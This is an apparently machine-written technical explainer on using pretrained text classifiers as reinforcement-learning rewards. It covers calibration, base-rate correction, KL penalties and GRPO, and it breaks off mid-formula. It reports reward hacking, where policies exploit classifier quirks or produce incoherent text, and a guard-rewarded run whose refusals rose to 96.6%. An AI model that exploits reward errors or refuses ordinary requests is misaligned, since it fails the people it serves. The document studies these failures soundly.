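# Off-the-shelf text classifiers as reward models under distribution and label shift

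## How a text classifier is turned into a reward

A text classifier is a model that takes a piece of writing and returns a number for how likely it is to belong to some category, such as toxic, positive or unsafe. Google's Perspective API, for example, scores online comments for toxicity. Since about 2019, researchers have also used such classifiers as the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes text, the classifier scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely.

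The classifier is often *off the shelf*, meaning that someone trained it earlier, for another purpose, on text that did not come from the language model now being trained. Its error rate on the language model's text is usually not well known, though its error rate on its training text may be. The language model's text also keeps changing, because each round of training changes the model.

### What the classifier computes

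A developer starts with a collection of texts y, each with a label c: say c = 1 for toxic and c = 0 for not toxic. The usual modern classifier is a pretrained language model with one small layer added on top. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same design for reward models. The network reads the whole text, and the added layer turns its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) into a single number, the logit z. The sigmoid function converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

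s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or equivalently z = log(s / (1 − s)).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and logits of 4 and 6 give about 0.98 and 0.998. The logit keeps increasing after the score has nearly levelled off, so it matters which of the two is used as the reward.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −[c·log s + (1 − c)·log(1 − s)], averaged over the collection. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the same loss for classifiers that judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that the expected loss is lowest when the score equals the true probability that the label is 1 given the text, P(c = 1 | y). This guarantee covers only the distribution the training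 texts came from, and the loss does not constrain the score of a text unlike anything in the collection.

### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the *policy*. It is written π(y|x) and gives a probability distribution over texts y given a prompt x. The *reference policy* π₀ is the same model before reinforcement learning.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) uses a typical setup. The policy is GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Each prompt is the first 10 to 15 tokens of a text from Real Toxicity Prompts, a public dataset. The policy generates a 30-token continuation for each prompt in a batch of 256. A toxicity detector scores each continuation without any human reading it, and the detector's raw logit for the label "neutral" is the reward r(x, y). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes four passes over the batch, raising the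 probability of continuations that did better than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. The updated policy generates the next batch. Text generated by the current policy is called an *on-policy sample*.

Left alone, this loop would push the policy toward whatever strings the detector scores highest, whether or not they are English. So developers usually charge the policy for moving away from π₀:

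R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

If the policy has become eight times as likely as the reference to write some continuation, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.08, and with β = 0.1 that continuation loses 0.21 of reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence the name *KL penalty*. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, say that the penalty keeps the output varied and keeps the policy in the range where the reward is valid. In their style tasks, the reward covered only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

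### The policy that training aims at

Taken together, the objective is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over texts that π writes. The maximum has a closed form:

π∗(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write both terms of J as one expectation and substitute π∗. For each prompt, J(π) = −β·KL(π ‖ π∗) + β·log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is at most zero, reaching zero only when π = π∗.

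In an example with invented numbers, 20% of the reference policy's continuations of a prompt are toxic, and the classifier gives toxic continuations a reward of −2 and all others +2. Under the optimal policy, 8.4% of continuations are toxic with β = 4, and 0.46% with β = 1. The formula only reweights continuations the reference policy could already produce, and all continuations in a group get the same reward, so their relative probabilities within the group don't change.

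In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π∗ is the posterior. They argue that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text (or texts, if several tie), even when the reward perfectly measures what people want. The penalty turns the task into matching a whole distribution, which preserves fluency and variety.

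The Bayesian reading is literal when r = log s, β = 1, and s is the probability that y carries the desired label. In that case π∗ is proportional to π₀(y|x)·s, so it is the reference policy conditioned on that label. Other choices of r and β give an update that is Bayesian in form but sharper or flatter than the evidence warrants. If the classifier is wrong, even a correct update gives a wrong posterior. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is always a proxy, with errors a policy can exploit.

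The reward r is commonly the logit, the probability s, or a yes-or-no verdict at some threshold. At a fixed β, this choice can greatly change the optimal policy. Suppose two texts score 0.99 and 0.90, are equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 0.1. With the verdict as reward, the optimal policy treats them alike if both fall on the same side of the threshold. With the probability, it favours the first by a factor of about 2.5, and with the logit, by a factor of about 26 billion. In practice, β would normally be set separately for each form of reward, so a β reported without the reward's scale is hard to interpret.

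Training moves the policy toward π∗, but a real run also stops short of it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, their policy's reward was still well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Comparing answers within a group

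PPO needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, which many recent projects use. The policy writes G answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward relative to the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

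Training then raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 answers per question. It added the KL penalty, weighted by β = 0.04, directly to the loss, so the penalty is not part of the advantage.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division by the standard deviation, so that A_i = r_i − mean(r). This variant, called Dr. GRPO, also drops a division by answer length that reduced the penalty on each token of long wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the variant's advantage equals, up to a constant factor, that of an older method that compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers.

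The division has a larger effect in lopsided groups. Suppose a classifier passes seven of eight answers (reward 1) and rejects one (reward 0). Without the division, the seven get advantages of +0.125 each and the rejected answer gets −0.875. With it, they get +0.38 and −2.65, about three times as much. In an even split, the division only doubles the advantages, from ±0.5 to ±1. Summed over the eight answers, though, the even group still has the larger total in absolute terms (8 against 5.3). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore overstates the effect when it describes the formula as shouting about nearly decided prompts and almost whispering about contested ones. But the single rejected answer in the lopsided group does get the largest advantage in magnitude, even if the classifier rejected it by mistake.

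When a classifier returns a continuous score, dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify small differences. Adding a constant to every reward in a group does not change the advantages in either version of the formula, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant does not change them in the version that divides by the standard deviation. In that version, a group with scores between 0.981 and 0.984 therefore produces advantages as large as a group with scores spread in the same pattern from 0.2 to 0.8. When a classifier returns only yes or no, a group with identical verdicts has no differences to learn from.

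### The first well-known case

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train language models on human preferences, and they built a test from a classifier so that they would know the true reward. They trained a small network to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, on a subsample with equal numbers of each, and used its log-odds as the reward. The policy was a version of GPT-2 first trained further on a corpus of books. It added 24 tokens to book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and the classifier scored each excerpt and its continuation together.

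The experiment worked as a test of the training method. The policy's reward rose, and a separate reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons did nearly as well as direct access to the classifier. But the setup also has most of the problems of reusing a classifier. The classifier was trained on product reviews and then used to score fiction. Its training texts were half positive and half negative, a proportion the experimenters chose and that there is no reason to expect in fiction.

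The same paper shows how much the mismatch hurt performance. The team trained another policy on 5,000 human comparisons, in which people picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. When labellers compared the two policies' output, they preferred the one trained on human judgments in 77% of contexts. Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar text, and part from the difference between a favourable review and a happy story, but the experiment can't separate the two.

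Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, soon extended the idea to classifiers for toxicity and for breaches of social norms, and they checked the classifiers on generated text first. Their toxicity classifier was right on 94% of held-out corpus sentences and agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 87% of sentences written by GPT-2. The error rate thus more than doubled on generated text, although they judged any shift "likely inconsequential". They measured this before any reinforcement learning, which can push the policy toward text that the classifier gets wrong.

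### Which classifiers developers reuse now, and why

The toxicity setup has become a standard testbed. *RL-IF* (2026) and *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) follow a published example from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and reward GPT-style models with the same hate-speech detector that *A Snapshot of Influence* used. All three projects measure the result with a second detector, which helps catch a policy that has only learned the first one's quirks. Other developers reward entailment, using a classifier that checks whether one text follows from another. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) uses stock classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and grammar to steer a model while it generates text, without any training.

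Larger projects tend to use *guard models*, classifiers built to screen chatbot prompts and answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run in which an answer received a reward of 1 if the guard classified both the answer and the reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise. A second guard then rated every answer safe, up from 65%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The guard correctly classified refusals as safe, but the reward left out everything else a user wants. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3% and the second guard still rated 98% of answers safe.

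*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used two such judges with GRPO: WildGuard, an open guard model, and Jev, a commercial service that returns only the probability of a label. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Jev's probability and a helpfulness term as the reward reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 0.287 to at most 0.033 on a standard test. For questions with right and wrong answers, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) takes a judge's probability that an answer is correct, adjusts it on mathematics problems, and uses the result as the reward.

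The main attraction of a ready-made classifier is its low cost. Lee and colleagues paid $0.14 to have Jev score 4,324 texts. One of their training runs produced 76,800 answers, so asking a single question about each would cost around $2.50 at that price. Ziegler and colleagues' policies each used two million samples, far more than anyone would pay people to read. A team using a ready-made classifier also doesn't have to recruit labellers or write instructions for them.

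The usual alternative is a reward model trained on the policy's own samples. The developer draws several answers per prompt from the reference policy, asks people which is best, and fits a model to their choices. Such a model typically learns only the *difference* in quality between answers to one prompt, while a classifier gives each text an absolute score. More importantly, the text the reward model first scores during policy training comes from the same source as the text it learned from, which is not true of an off-the-shelf classifier. This match weakens as the policy changes, so Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh labels during some runs and retrained the reward model on them. *DeepSeekMath* describes a similar cycle.

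### Kinds of mismatch

"Unfamiliar text" covers several problems, and a correction for one can do harm when the actual problem is another. P denotes the distribution of texts and labels the classifier learned from, and Q denotes the distribution it now scores.

- *Covariate shift*: the mix of texts changes, but the chance of each label given the text stays the same. Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(c|y) = P(c|y). A classifier trained on forum comments now scores short stories, and any given sentence is as likely to count as toxic in the one place as in the other.
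- *Label shift*: the *base rate*, the share of texts whose true label is positive, changes, but the texts within each class look the same. Q(c) ≠ P(c), while Q(y|c) = P(y|c). Toxic comments drop from one in ten to one in a hundred, and those that remain read just like the earlier ones.
- *A change in the meaning of the label*, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls concept shift: the same text now deserves a different label. Q(c|y) ≠ P(c|y), while Q(y) = P(y). "He's a killer" is an insult under one forum's rules and praise under another's.

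*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses a medical example to explain the difference between covariate shift and label shift. In an epidemic, more people have pneumonia, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. This is label shift, and it makes a person with a cough more likely to have pneumonia than before the epidemic. Under covariate shift, the probability of pneumonia given a cough would stay the same. Label shift also changes how likely an ambiguous comment is to be toxic. As toxicity becomes rarer, that probability falls, even though the comment's text is the same.

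Safety datasets often define "unsafe" differently, so the same classifier can be good on one and mediocre on another. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe or as safe. On Aegis, a strictly labelled set of prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version scores 90.8 on F1 (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) when controversial counts as unsafe, and 76.3 when it counts as safe. On OpenAI's moderation set, which is labelled more permissively, it scores 68.3 when controversial counts as unsafe and 80.7 when it counts as safe.

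A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, if a toxicity classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. Cross-entropy training should produce calibrated scores, but Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making its scores more extreme. The scores are then also more extreme on new examples, which the network classifies correctly less often.

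The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort n texts into bins B_m by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of positives, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n)·|share positive in B_m − average score in B_m|.

Suppose a classifier gives 900 of 1,000 comments an average score of 0.05, and 2% of them are toxic. It gives the other 100 an average score of 0.80, and 60% of them are toxic. The ECE is only 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.047, even though the average score is 20 points too high on the comments the classifier flags. ECE also depends on the texts as well as the classifier, so a different mix of comments would give a different value.

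A classifier can also have a low ECE and still miss texts it should catch. One that gave every text the base rate as its score would have an ECE of zero but be useless as a reward. On a set of human-labelled chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.014 for Jev and 0.056 for WildGuard. Jev still classified 30 of the 267 harmful answers as safe, each with a confidence of at least 0.93.

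## How miscalibrated scores change what the policy learns

A miscalibrated classifier can still train the same policy as a calibrated one, depending on the kind of error and on whether the developer uses the logit or the probability as the reward. If every logit is off by the same amount, the error doesn't affect the policy when the reward is the logit. When the reward is the probability, the same error can turn an answer's advantage from negative to positive.

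Developers use the classifier's output as a logit z, a probability s, a log-probability log s, or a pass/fail verdict. Except in discussions of toxicity, s is the probability of the label the developer wants more of.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A wrong base rate produces exactly this kind of uniform error. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is positive are the odds before anyone reads it, times a likelihood ratio that measures how much more typical the text is of positives than of negatives. Under label shift the texts within each class stay the same, so the likelihood ratio does too, and only the prior odds need replacing. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction this way. Let p be the share of positives in the training collection and q the share in the text the classifier now scores.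 The corrected score s′ satisfies

s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) · [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)].

Taking logarithms gives z′ = z + k, with k = log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, so p = 0.5. It gives a new solution a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. But the policy's problems are so hard that only 1% of its solutions are correct. The new prior odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9/99 = 1/11, and the corrected score is 1/12, or 0.083. The constant k is −log 99, about −4.6.

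The correction never changes which of two texts scores higher, so rebalancing the classes can't improve a classifier's ranking, as Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) prove in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*. For logistic regression, *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that discarding some of the negatives biases the intercept but not the slopes, and that adding the logarithm of the fraction kept to the intercept corrects it. Balancing a collection with 1% positives means keeping one negative in 99, so the correction is again −log 99.

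The formula fails if the rebalancing changed the texts as well as their proportions. SMOTE, a popular method for tabular data, creates artificial minority examples by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the formula to classifiers trained this way, and their expected calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. A developer who rebalances a toxicity dataset with machine-written insults should expect a similar problem, since those insults may not read like real ones.

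The formula also needs q, which developers have to estimate when they don't know it. During reinforcement learning, q changes as the policy improves and differs from prompt to prompt.

### Why a logit reward is immune

With the logit as reward, none of this matters to the optimal policy. Put z + k in place of z:

π∗(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(z/β)·exp(k/β).

The last factor is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so the normalising constant Z(x) absorbs it. Each prompt has its own Z(x), so k can differ between prompts. A hard problem might need k = −4.6, and an easy one, where 90% of solutions are correct, might need k = +2.2. Neither correction would change the optimum.

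*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states that two rewards have the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *DDO-RM* for a fixed set of candidate answers, where subtracting the average reward leaves the target probabilities unchanged.

GRPO removes any constant added to every reward when it subtracts the group's mean. PPO has no group mean to subtract, but the constant still leaves its expected update unchanged, because it pushes probabilities up and down by amounts that average to zero over the policy's samples. It does add noise to individual batches. *Direct Preference Optimization* warns that such noise can make learning unstable unless a value network or another baseline is used to subtract the constant.

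### What happens to the other three forms

In the other forms, the constant k is inside a nonlinear function. For example, the corrected probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z−k)), so subtracting a constant afterwards cannot remove the effect of k.

The policy learns from differences in reward between sampled answers. For two answers with similar logits, that difference is roughly the slope of the reward curve times the difference in logit. The slope is 1 everywhere for the logit, 1 − s for the log-probability and s(1 − s) for the probability. For a verdict, it is zero except at the threshold, where the reward jumps. For the grader above, the correction changes the slopes as follows.

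| Original score | Corrected score | s(1 − s), original | s(1 − s), corrected | 1 − s, original | 1 − s, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.910 | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

When the reward is the probability, the correction moves its steepest point from an original score of 0.50 to 0.99. Without the correction, the reward is most sensitive around 0.50, where about 1% of solutions are correct. It barely separates scores of 0.99 and 0.999, although half the solutions at the first score are correct and 91% at the second. Near 0.90, the slope is about the same with or without the correction.

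Without the correction, the log-probability, log s, flattens out at high scores. With it, the slope of log s with respect to the logit z stays close to 1 for all but the best solutions, because log s is nearly equal to z when s is small.

For toxicity, the label the developer wants is usually the more common one, and the log-probability behaves in the opposite way. If s is the probability that a comment is toxic, the reward is log(1 − s), whose slope has size s. Correcting for the rarity of toxicity reduces the size of the slope from 0.90 to 0.083 for a comment that originally scored 0.90, which weakens the pressure on that comment. The size of the probability's slope is s(1 − s) whichever label the developer wants.

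The change can be large enough to reverse an update. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a hard problem, with original scores of 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.999. Their corrected scores are 0.001, 0.015, 0.083 and 0.910. GRPO, with division by the standard deviation, gives these advantages:

| Reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, original or corrected | −1.21 | −0.43 | +0.11 | +1.53 |
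| Log-probability, original | −1.70 | +0.24 | +0.67 | +0.79 |
| Log-probability, corrected | −1.39 | −0.33 | +0.37 | +1.35 |
| Probability, original | −1.57 | −0.14 | +0.72 | +1.00 |
| Probability, corrected | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.44 | +1.73 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5, original | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5, corrected | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The third solution has a one-in-twelve chance of being correct. Training makes the policy more likely to produce it (+0.72) if the reward is the original probability, but less likely (−0.44) if the reward is the corrected probability. If the reward is the original verdict, the second, third and fourth solutions all receive the same reward.

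When the reward is pass/fail, correcting the score for the base rate is the same as moving the threshold. In this example, the corrected score reaches 0.5 only when the original reaches 0.99. Korbak and colleagues describe a strict version of this reward, a filter that removes every rejected text and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A wrong base rate then changes which texts the filter removes.

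### Overconfidence and uneven errors

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. In the simplest case, called a temperature error, every logit is too large by the same factor a, so the classifier returns a·z instead of the correct z. Since exp(a·z/β) = exp(z/(β/a)), the optimal policy is the one a calibrated classifier would give with β/a in place of β. For example, a classifier whose logits are twice as large as they should be, used with β = 0.1, has the same optimal policy as a calibrated one used with β = 0.05. A developer who tunes β by looking at the output has already compensated for the error without measuring it.

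If an overconfident classifier multiplies its score z by a factor a, GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, even if a differs by prompt. Dr. GRPO omits this division and so keeps the factor. Even in GRPO, the division doesn't remove the factor if the developer adds a second reward, such as a helpfulness score h. The total is then a·z + h, and the overconfident classifier counts for more than the developer intended.

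All of this assumes that the reward is the logit. If the reward is the probability, overconfidence pushes scores too close to 0 or 1, which flattens the differences among scores near the same end. A smaller β can't restore those differences.

An error that varies between answers to the same prompt is worse, because none of these steps can remove it. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the logit of any solution that ends with a confident summary, correct or not. The optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of such solutions by e^(2/β), which is 7.4 for β = 1 and about 55 for β = 0.5. If half the answers in a group end that way, subtracting the group mean changes their bonus to +1 and gives the others −1. The bonus cancels only when every answer in the group has the summary, which happens after the policy has learned to write it.

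Errors that depend only on the score can also affect what the policy learns if they change the logit nonlinearly instead of scaling it by a single factor. If a classifier's logits are correct up to 2 but twice as large as they should be above that, its ranking is perfect, but the best answers in each group get too much of the credit. Correcting this requires fitting a curve to labelled examples, because adding a constant or multiplying by a single factor can't fix it.

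### Where the constant matters after all

A developer who uses logits may still need the right base rate, most obviously to set a threshold. Saerens and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with equal classes and tested it on collections with varying proportions. When 10% of the test cases were positive, correcting with the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When half were positive, the correction left accuracy at 87.0%.

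A constant error in a logit also matters when rewards are multiplied together. If the reward is the product of a logit z and a helpfulness score h, an error of k turns z·h into z·h + k·h. The extra term depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel. With k = −4.6, it penalizes helpfulness. Summing logits avoids this problem because the constant errors add up to another constant.

The constant also matters if one option has a fixed reward. Suppose a refusal always gets 0 and any other answer gets its logit. The solution with a score of 0.90 has a reward of +2.2 before the correction and −2.4 after it. With β = 1, the correction lowers the optimal policy's odds of giving that solution rather than refusing by a factor of 99. If the classifier also scores the refusal, both rewards include the same constant, and it cancels out again.

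Finally, some methods compare answers across prompts. A developer may keep the top-scoring tenth of all samples for further fine-tuning, or drop the prompts with the lowest average reward. Each prompt's k then affects which prompts stay in the training data. Even without such a filter, bounded rewards give some prompts more weight than others. Unless the method divides by the spread of each group's rewards, prompts with scores near 0.5 produce the biggest updates, and a wrong base rate changes which prompts score near 0.5.

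### What trained policies show

The closest experiments vary the shape of the reward and not the classifier's base rate, so they test the argument only in part.

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) shows how well an uncorrected log-probability can work as a reward. The reward was an existing entailment classifier's log-probability that a news article supports a summary. With light regularisation (equivalent to β of about 0.11), the share of summaries the classifier accepted rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters, who had to reject a summary for any slight deviation from the article, accepted 27% before training and 57% after.

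Compared with the raters' scores, the classifier's were about 37 points too high at the start and 38 points too high at the end. The policy still improved by about 30 points on both measures, so the classifier evidently ranked summaries well enough to train on. The summaries also got shorter, from about 22 words to 18, which may account for some of the gain, since there is less to get wrong in a shorter summary.

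*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares three of the four forms directly. Its score is the probability the policy itself gives to a known reference answer after writing out its reasoning, rather than a classifier's output. On short mathematics answers, the three forms did about equally well when the model always chose its most likely next token. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 43% to 44% of a standard test set with each form.

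On long proofs, the probability reward was close to zero for every attempt because the chance of reproducing a whole proof word for word is tiny, so training hardly changed the model. The log-probability reward did improve the model's predictions, but only to the level of ordinary supervised training, and the written reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. The team subtracted the group average from the rewards without dividing by the spread, so tiny rewards gave tiny updates. A corrected classifier score would have the same weakness when positives are very rare.

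Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) transform the reward deliberately. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, they argue that a logit reward keeps favouring improvements nobody would notice. With β = 1, raising an answer's probability of being good from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the answer 10 times as likely under the logit and 1.01 times as likely under the log-probability. For a classifier trained on texts labelled good or bad, they recommend the log-probability, using the same Bayesian reading of the objective as Korbak and colleagues.

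Their experiments used reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt. They therefore subtracted a reference reward and used log σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid. For harmlessness, the reference was the same reward model's score for a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the scores for the starting model's answers to that prompt. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained this way beat those trained on the raw reward. Their answers also less often contained features the reward models overvalued, such as list formatting or advice to consult a professional.

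Subtracting the reference score and applying the log-sigmoid worked only in combination. Subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, as the cancellation argument predicts, and using the log-sigmoid alone made the policy worse than the raw reward did. The order of the two steps explains why, and the same reasoning applies to classifiers with a wrong base rate. If the same classifier scores the answer and a reference answer to the same prompt, then (z + k) − (z_ref + k) = z − z_ref, so k cancels before the log-sigmoid can turn it into something other than a constant. A developer can then have a bounded reward without knowing the base rate, but that reward measures how much better an answer is than the reference rather than how likely it is to be good.

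Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested more ways of reshaping the reward, again with a reward model trained on comparisons. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO. Another language model then compared Gemma's answers from before and after PPO, adjusting for length, so a win rate of 50% would mean no change. Training on the raw reward produced a win rate of 0.1% and incoherent text full of impressive words. Their own method, σ(r − r_ref), which applies a sigmoid to the answer's reward minus that of a reference answer, reached 70.8%. One reference answer per prompt was enough, but the sigmoid without a reference did much worse.

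Two of the other methods only shift and rescale the reward. Subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation gave 0.03%, and mapping the running minimum and maximum to 0 and 1 gave 67.0%. If rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing β, the second method probably worked because it divides by the full range, which is several times the standard deviation, making the reward smaller and the KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues' PPO normalises its advantages only after adding the KL penalty, so the reward's scale still matters. They also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the raw reward. Some of the damage that better shaping prevented may therefore have come from a β that was too small.

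The log-sigmoid reached only 47.6% in this comparison, slightly worse than no training. This doesn't fit well with Wang and colleagues' results, but they tried many values of β, whereas Fu and colleagues compared the methods at only one. The log-sigmoid is also nearly straight for answers that score well below the reference, so it restrains the policy only at high scores. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's preferences tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that, which favours a curve that flattens early.

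Shaping made much less difference under GRPO, which has no value network to destabilise and already removes the reward's scale. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell during training from about 0.68 to 0.52 under the raw reward, but only to 0.62 under the sigmoid reward. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the final win rate was slightly higher under the raw reward, at 0.84 compared with 0.81.

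## Class imbalance and a falling base rate, with toxicity as the case

Toxic comments are a small minority in most collections, so the scores of a classifier trained on one reflect that rarity. A developer can correct this afterwards by adding a constant to every logit. The collection may also contain too few toxic comments for the classifier to learn to recognise new ones, and no later adjustment can correct that.

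Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, trained a toxicity classifier on a commonly used dataset from a Kaggle competition, with 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. They then used the classifier as the reward for GPT-2. The base rate of toxic comments in this dataset is 10.3%, which in log-odds is log(160/1,400), or about −2.17.

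An ideal classifier's logit is log(p/(1 − p)) plus the log likelihood ratio, where p is the share of toxic comments in the training set. Counting labels gives the first term, but the classifier has to learn the second from examples. If the training set contains no sarcastic insults, the classifier may score them as harmless. Adding a constant to the logits would not correct this error, because it would raise every comment's logit by the same amount.

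How well the classifier learns the rare class depends more on the number of rare examples than on their share. The Kaggle set has plenty of toxic comments overall, but a type of insult found in one in 10,000 of its comments has only 16 examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) similarly argues that the base-rate correction is less reliable when a classifier has little data on a rare class, because the classifier generalises poorly to new members of that class.

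If the reward is the logit, the constant cancels and only the classifier's poor learning affects the policy. Toxic texts of a kind it doesn't recognise get too high a reward compared with other answers to the same prompt.

### Resampling

The most common remedy for imbalance is to balance the training set. *Undersampling* discards examples of the common class, which would be 1.24 million comments in the Kaggle set. *Oversampling* repeats examples of the rare class, so each toxic comment would appear almost nine times. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class. All three set p to 0.5, which makes the first part of the logit zero, so every logit is about 2.17 too high for text with the original base rate.

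van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three on medical data. They used logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, with 2,695 patients in the training set, 518 of whom had malignant tumours. Balancing the data did not improve the ranking. With or without it, the model scored a random malignant case above a random benign one 79% to 80% of the time. But balancing made the logits too high by 1.32 to 1.50 on average. The formula predicts 1.44 (the log of 2,177/518), so nearly all of the error was the constant.

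At the usual threshold of 0.5, balancing raised the share of malignant tumours the models detected from about 30% to around 70%, but lowered the share of benign tumours they correctly classified as benign from 96% to around 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the base rate, had a similar effect on the models trained on the original data. In simulations where 1% of cases were positive, balancing never improved the median ranking, and undersampling often made it worse.

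Other studies mostly agree. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* found that logistic regression and tree-based models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated, and that a correction formula generally improved their calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a re-analysis of a range of published clinical prediction tasks, found that resampling often worsened the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. It also warns that repeating rare examples can lead a model to overfit them. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, the damage from undersampling grew steeply with the imbalance. At 70 negatives per positive, the main problem was how few examples remained, which a constant correction can't fix.

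*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers, 37 of which propose methods in the SMOTE family. In the papers that proposed them, the new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found smaller gains when the classifier was strong and the threshold was tuned. Intharah and colleagues argue that any new method should have to beat class weighting and a tuned threshold, which take less computation.

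These studies all used tabular data. A pretrained language model has already learned something about insults, so a classifier built on one may need fewer toxic examples than a model trained from scratch. But the shift in the logit does not depend on the type of data, provided the model fits the balanced set well.

### Loss weighting and logit adjustment

Instead of changing the data, a developer can make mistakes on toxic comments count more. With weight w on the toxic class, the expected loss for a text whose true probability of being toxic is η is

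−[ w·η·log s + (1 − η)·log(1 − s) ].

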